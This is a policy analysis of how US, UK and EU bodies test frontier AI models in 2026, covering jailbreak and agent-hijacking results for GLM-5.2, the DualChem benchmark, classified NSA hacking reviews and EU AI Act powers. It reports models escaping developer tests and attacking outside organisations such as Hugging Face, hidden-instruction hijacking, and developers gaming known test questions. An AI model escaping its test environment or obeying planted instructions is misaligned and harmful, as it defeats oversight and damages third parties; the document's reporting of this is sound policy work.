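The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that staff made, even when they used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, since anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals altogether.

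GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. Staff tried 31 published attacks, and none succeeded. The centre reported this clearly and said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. This is some evidence that the centre's interest in competition with China did not determine its findings.

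### DualChem and the case for secret tests

In February 2025 the centre signed a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing and training data. Scale AI built the first benchmark under the agreement, DualChem, which came out in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped decide what the questions should cover.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemists on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. Earlier safety tests mostly used obviously harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

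Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model reached about 67%. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. Those without a model scored about 32%, compared with about 48% for those with help from one. That is a sizeable uplift, though Sehwag does not say whether the people without a model could search the internet.

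The people with help also scored about the same as an average model alone. These people may have added little to the answers, and might even have made them worse when working with one of the best models. But none of these scores measures whether someone could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Many models recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Refusing every question with a possible harmful use would make the models useless to honest chemists. Models would instead have to judge how serious each risk is, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts.

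Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely used ones. An overfitted model has learned to do well on a test's particular questions without becoming equally good at the subject, so a regulator that relied on that test would overestimate the model's ability.

A developer that knew the questions could also make a dangerous model look safe by training it to refuse those 600 questions, even though it would still answer thousands of similar ones. A held-out test makes this much harder, but the government then has to find reviewers it trusts to check the questions.

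Scale has a commercial interest in DualChem's success, because a finding that existing tests miss an important danger helps the company sell new ones. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government wanted, and Sehwag's announcement ends by inviting customers to talk to Scale's experts about their projects.

Scale's sale of training data may be a bigger problem. Customers who buy data to improve their models would benefit from seeing the secret questions, so the government has to trust Scale to keep its testing and data businesses apart. There is no evidence that Scale has shown anyone the questions. Fenkell also says analysing the results and making policy should be the government's job. Even so, a government that wants independent evidence should own its most important tests and control who can see them. Whittlestone and Clark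 recommended much the same in 2021.

### Money and leadership

According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The secret hacking benchmark that Canal priced at $1 million to $2 million would use 10% to 20% of the centre's annual budget, not including the cost of testing models.

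The centre's workload is growing. It evaluates frontier models and has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI during procurement. This is close to what Huang wanted NIST to do in 2022. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

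No statute created the centre, so the administration can rename it, reorganise it or close it without asking Congress. In early 2025 most of its staff were still on probation and so easy to dismiss, and they expected cuts from Musk's government cost-cutting project. Axios reported that objections in Congress, support from technology companies and the staff's technical skills had helped save their jobs.

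The centre lost two directors in 2026. The White House had chosen a former Anthropic researcher to lead it, but in April asked the researcher to resign within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall took over by early May and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

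Any organisation would struggle to keep good staff in these conditions. A director who expects to last only a few months has little reason to start a year-long study or risk a dispute with the White House over its results.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information. The officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

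A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly that the administration was treating the safety of AI models as a matter for security officials to decide in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

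Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since closer ties would reduce the risk, which Whittlestone and Clark saw, that a measurement body would have no link to the right officials. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office probably had a similar benefit.

The British government announced its change publicly, however, and AISI kept publishing. Because the American arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot easily learn who gave an instruction or whether a finding changed after it reached the White House. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. The centre has continued to issue guidance on how to run tests, including the November draft on uplift studies, but the public cannot learn from it what the centre's own tests found.

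Closer ties may still bring the money their defenders hope for. If so, the administration could answer much of the criticism by putting the reporting line in writing and letting the centre's scientists publish unclassified findings without political approval.

### Attempts to give the centre a legal basis

A House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the bill on 18 June. Roll Call (2026) reported later that month that the House Science Committee had approved it unanimously.

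The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is twice the present budget but about a quarter of the British one. Congress would still have to include the money in its annual spending bills before the centre could receive it. A broader draft that Obernolte had released two weeks earlier with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, also wanted more money for the centre, but warned against a change that might delay the bill.

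Title I of the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would also give the centre a basis in law, alongside provisions on voluntary standards and testbeds.

By mid-September, none of the bills that Obernolte and Trahan had made from their draft had reached the House floor. Obernolte said in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that leaders might combine them into one bill for a vote in December. Nobody on the committee had voted against the centre, but combining the bills could either help the centre's bill or sink it. The draft also includes a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models, which is the most disputed part of the package.

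A law establishing the centre would make it harder to close, but would not give its testers a right of access to companies' models unless Congress included one. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give that right to the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit powerful models for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would do the reviews, so the centre could lose much of its most important work even if another bill gave it a secure legal basis.

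Like the two testbed bills, all of these will lapse in January unless they become law first. The next Congress will be under some pressure to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

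## Classified US testing under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, while the NIST centre was testing models under its agreements with developers, President Trump ordered a separate system of classified tests. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only how well models can hack. It gives final authority to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic spying agency. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order gives nobody the power to stop a release. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

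### What the order says

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build the system, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The three agencies had to develop a classified set of hacking tests and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not describe the tests or give the threshold. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent would not be covered unless it also met the hacking threshold.

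The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together.

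The order's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release, as The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* did. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days without anyone violating the order.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The president gave up little by including this clause, because Just Security explains that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. The clause also applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the power to control exports.

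The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It says the director makes "such a determination", just after a sentence about setting the threshold, designating models and sharing the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. On any reading, the director must consult several officials, but as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out, the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST.

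### From 90 days to 30

A draft from May allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold off, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order, both in the section on frontier models.

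Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, and 90 contain about 64. The shorter period still meets the EU code's 20 days, so it is defensible if the testers get full access on the first day, but it leaves them little time to check whether a developer's fix has worked. The order does not say what happens if the agencies haven't finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a danger. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

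Money and staff may limit the tests as much as time does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmark. CISA had already lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead in its place.

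### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Three days later, officials briefed a small group of companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (The Standard). The officials said the government would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

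Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The framework also seems to exempt models that anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the briefing, and The Standard suggests that it is meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

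If the reports are right, the exemption is a serious weakness. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because developers can withdraw a dangerous closed model but can't recall an open-weight one. If the secret threshold were roughly the ability of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and open-weight models followed at the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured, they would cross the threshold between August and November 2026 without any government review.

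Secrecy may also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme, because those that have not seen the framework don't know what they would be agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. By then the dispute had also reached the courts. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September.

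### The halt to publication at NIST

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the NIST centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government carried out the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

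Budd (2026) objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose classified testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones. Budd asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

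The centre published at least one review during the supposed pause. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model described above, on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The release came five weeks after the Journal's report and two weeks before the framework was due.

NIST's other publications since then have been about methods. On 7 August it issued a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to tailor evaluations to particular uses. The advice on containing agents followed in October and the draft on uplift studies in November. None of these documents contains the centre's findings on an unreleased American model.

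The most likely explanation is that the administration stopped reports based on developers' private models but allowed one on a Chinese model that anyone could download. Such a report reveals no American company's secrets and suits an administration that wants to show American models are ahead. But no public document states this rule, and officials may have made an exception. The GLM-5.2 report also gave hacking scores for several American models for comparison, which suggests that the government can publish such scores without revealing how to carry out an attack.

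### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, that week. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software vulnerabilities.

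The instruction applied only to foreigners, but the models became unavailable to everyone, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check the nationality of all its users. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It came without warning, and customers learned from it that the government could shut off a service they depended on.

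The bureau acted weeks before the classified tests were due to be ready, so it could not have relied on their results. It had also published no standard for how good at hacking a model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before the government would restrict it. Anthropic therefore could not have checked Fable 5 against the government's requirements before releasing it, and other developers could not tell whether their models might also be restricted.

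The decision may still have been right. If the tip was accurate, every day of delay gave attackers more time, and the government could not have waited months for a finished standard. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with required disclosures and a right to go to court.

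Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the export controls were a justified emergency measure or retaliation. In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the feud influenced the export controls. With a published standard, others could have checked that denial, at least in part, by seeing whether Fable 5 failed it and whether rival models did too.

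### Whether review is still voluntary

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

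The OpenAI case supports part of this argument. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI probably took that into account. It may also have agreed that a short delay was prudent. The delay lasted 12 days. In practice, the government influenced when the public got the model, a power the order does not give it.

There is less evidence that politics decided who could release what. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's, and the Brennan Center notes that AI developers have donated to Trump's projects while lobbying for exemptions. These are reasons to expect abuse, but they don't show that it happened. However, when De Mooy wrote in August, about 100 organisations had early access and the government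 had published no criteria for choosing them, so abuse could continue for a long time before anyone outside noticed.

### The case for the administration's approach

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private. According to the order, advanced AI strengthens the country but creates new dangers, which the government should address by working with companies and not through "overly burdensome regulation". Trump told reporters in the summer that overly tight restrictions could put the United States behind China.

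Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a better defence of secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review's real value is the head start it gives the government in finding out what new models can do. The government could use that knowledge to defend its own networks or attack an enemy's, and would want to keep it private in either case. The AI policy think tank IAPS also considers classified benchmarks and closer cooperation with industry important steps towards managing the risks more systematically.

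This is a good reason to keep results secret, but a weaker one for keeping the threshold secret, because developers need to know the threshold to tell whether the review applies to them. The government has published similar thresholds for decades in its export rules, which state the encryption key length or computer speed that makes a product subject to control, while keeping its methods for assessing those products secret. De Mooy recommends the same approach for AI. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) likewise accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but not for the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

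A threshold for hacking ability is harder to specify than a key length. If officials published a precise score on a named test, a developer could tune its model to score just below it. Officials could instead describe the kind of ability that concerns them, such as taking over a company network without human help. AISI published results of that kind for Mythos Preview without releasing instructions for an attack. Such a description would be less exact than the secret test, but a developer could use it to predict whether its next model was likely to need a review.

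Some critics think the government does not need to test models at all. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute a month before the order, Lyons (2026) points out that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and voluntarily held the model back. Lyons expects reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to make other companies act responsibly, and warns that large developers can afford a government review more easily than start-ups can.

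Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can act responsibly without a mandate, but not that every developer will. The case for relying on companies' own testing also weakened over the summer, when models escaped from such tests and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. If the tip about Fable 5 was correct, Anthropic's testing also missed a way around its safeguards. Lyons's objection to certifying models as safe is stronger, but under the order the NSA only has to measure one ability, which is easier.

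The administration has since moved closer to Lyons's position. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, like the NSA review, but it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. For biological and chemical threats, the companies' promises now provide some of the checks that a broader government test might have provided.

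### An outside check on the NSA

If the NSA writes the test, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, its mistakes may go unnoticed. NIST staff found the cheating on the centre's hacking tests only by searching old records. A similar fault in a classified test could lead the NSA to designate the wrong models for months.

The Federation of American Scientists' remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. The proposal names several with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure premises and technical staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers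 whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

These assessors would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. The proposal describes their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help them start quickly, but a centre that hopes to renew its contract may hesitate to say that the NSA's test is bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* offers a partial solution. It would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new centre of this kind, whose staff could check the NSA's work while answering to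 a civilian department.

The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time. To avoid using up the 30 days, the assessor could check the tests and the threshold before any model arrives, then review a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards.

### What a civilian regulator can learn

Suppose a banking regulator wants to know whether a new model puts banks at risk. If the regulator hears that the NSA has designated the model, it learns that the model's hacking ability is above a secret threshold, but not how far above or against what sort of system. If it hears of no designation, it learns almost nothing, because the model might have scored below the threshold, its developer might never have submitted it, or it might be an open model that the framework exempts.

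Some civilian officials can see more, since the Treasury, CISA and NIST all have a role in designing the process. But an official who has read a classified result cannot cite it in a public rule, and would have trouble using it to defend a decision that a company disputed. The order mentions sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not with regulators outside the group that runs the process.

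A warning issued on 2 December 2026 gives some idea of what civilians can expect. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies said the threat was not immediate and widespread, and urged industry to upgrade its systems faster. They did not name the affected systems or give technical requirements. A banking regulator could use the warning to tell banks to upgrade faster, but not to tell them which systems to replace first.

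De Mooy suggests that the government could, without revealing secret findings, publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also promptly announce any restriction that resulted from a review and give the reason. Civilian regulators would need a little more. For each covered model, the NSA could tell them what kinds of system the model can attack and whether the developer's safeguards were on during the tests. Regulators could then decide which industries to warn, and commission their own unclassified tests once the model was on sale.

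Regulators abroad may get even less. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its work depends on.

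## The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model and fine the developer for refusing, which neither AISI nor the American testers can do. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act, and it uses them through its AI Office. By early December, it had sent developers many questions but had not announced a test of any model under the Act.

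### From an alert to a fine

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out a sequence of steps that starts with an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, though the Commission can act without one. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert needs 31 votes. It does not oblige the Commission to do anything.

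The Commission can ask developers for the records they must keep under the Act and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*).

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly, after consulting a board that represents the member states. The Office can do this to check that the developer is obeying the Act, but only if the developer's documents were not enough. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without first asking for documents. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

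If the results are bad, the Commission can act under Article 93. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so testing is a legal precondition for this measure. It may request that a model's sale be restricted, or that the model be withdrawn or recalled, wherever "necessary and appropriate", even without such an evaluation. The harsher measures oddly have the looser condition, though a court would probably still expect good evidence. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

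Fines enforce all of this. Article 101 sets the ceiling:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × worldwide annual turnover

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. The maximum is the same whether a developer refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a request to withdraw a model. A company that expected a terrible result might therefore be tempted to refuse the test and pay the fine.

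*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, makes that strategy riskier. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. However, Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders, so the first developer to receive one may well ask the EU's courts whether an implementing regulation can create them.

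### Access like an employee's

Article 92 mentions only access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The July regulation goes much further, letting the Commission ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. As written, this is at least as deep as AL3, the top level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

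The regulation also lets the Commission specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow for a serious test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would help keep held-out questions secret when the model stays on the developer's servers. But without those logs, the developer might not see a test agent attacking something it shouldn't, so the Commission's testers would have to monitor for that themselves.

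None of Articles 90 to 93 requires the Commission to publish its findings. Outsiders might learn about a bad result only if it led to a public measure or a fine.

### What changed on 2 August

Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the result in May 2026. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Mythos without agreeing to give them access, although AISI had already tested the model.

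Since August, the European Commission has been able to require developers to give it access to their models for evaluation. However, it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks, its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after Anthropic granted access, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). AFP describes the access as negotiated rather than ordered, even though the Commission's powers had been in force for more than a month. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its tests were not an evaluation under Article 92.

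### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

Most leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators but could not appoint any. Good evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter a lot.

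The code gives the Commission more evidence than it could gather alone, but the developer picks the evaluator who produces it and negotiates the terms. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it does both itself.

The Commission seems to know this is a weak point. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that it sent its first formal requests for information in late August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests concerned copyright and training data. A separate set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains that the Commission asked what access outside evaluators get, what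 developers do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. A developer that has signed the code and gives evaluators a week with a heavily filtered model now has to disclose that, and can be fined for a misleading answer.

### What the AI Office can test itself

In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027,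 which would be an increase of more than half.

Besides testing, these staff hold the compliance dialogues, read developers' safety reports and handle complaints. Hiring has also been slow. When the office had about 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, though it had attracted strong researchers, including one from AISI. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser, and his job includes supporting model testing.

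The office buys much of its technical help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which concern a model's effects on society. Under the tender notice, reposted in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, contractors would build new tests that stay private to the Commission.

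The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years modelling how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, building benchmarks, and assessing frontier models. If the other lots also last three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year. That is perhaps a third of the American centre's budget, though it excludes the AI Office's own staff.

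The Commission also has its own science service, the Joint Research Centre, which has published technical studies on how to classify general-purpose models. This research helps the Commission decide which models the strictest rules should cover, but it is separate from testing what a criminal could do with a new model.

The choice of contractors suggests that there are few qualified testers. EquiStamp, Chris Canal's evaluation company, is a subcontractor on the CBRN lot. SecureBio, which is building the biological tests, had already won a similar contract from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). Europe therefore doesn't have to start from nothing, but if SecureBio has missed a route to a biological weapon, both governments might miss it too.

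### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big case may come from the hacking incidents of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

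On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. The report relied on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had announced no proceedings by 5 December.

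The Commission imposes fines through formal proceedings, which do not require it to test a model. Under the July regulation, a company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Bloomberg notes that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

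Some people worry that the incidents will take up too much of the office's attention. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026)). The two units have 71 people in total, so the office has to choose what to focus on.

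### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The companies may reply that the Act did not apply to these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market (quoted in Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). On this reading, OpenAI had no duties under the Act for the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the Commission could not have demanded access to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

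A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is appealing because the exemption exists to protect experiments, not the people an experiment might accidentally attack. But it fits the definition poorly, since breaking into a company's servers is not the same as putting a model on the market.

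The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing as well as selling them. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of its own research, without showing that the escape put the model on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials are considering a similar argument.

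OpenAI could argue that Article 55 covers a model's development only if the model eventually goes on sale. A court might accept that for a model that is never released, but developers often don't know at the start which models they will sell. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model already on the EU market when the tests took place, which could matter in Anthropic's case.

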